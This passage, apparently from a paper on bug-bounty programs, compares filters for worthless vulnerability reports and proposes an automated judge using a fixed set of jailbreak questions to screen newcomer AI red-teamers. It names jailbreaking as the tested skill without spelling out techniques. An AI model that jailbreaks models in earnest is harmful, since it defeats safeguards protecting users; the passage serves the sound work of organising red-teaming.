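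Oyama and colleagues prefer filters that remove worthless reports without putting off good hunters, provided the filters rarely reject real flaws. Such filters are hard to build for reports of code flaws. Russchen says in *Advanced triggers feature launches to further improve signal* that a HackerOne screening service launched in 2018 cut unwanted reports by 30 to 40% for most customers, so more than half of the unwanted reports still got through. The language-model filter that Zheng and colleagues tested also rejected some valid reports. An automated judge with a fixed set of jailbreak questions comes closer to the kind of filter Oyama and colleagues prefer, because newcomers can fail repeatedly without losing a deposit or damaging their record, and nobody has to read the failed attempts.
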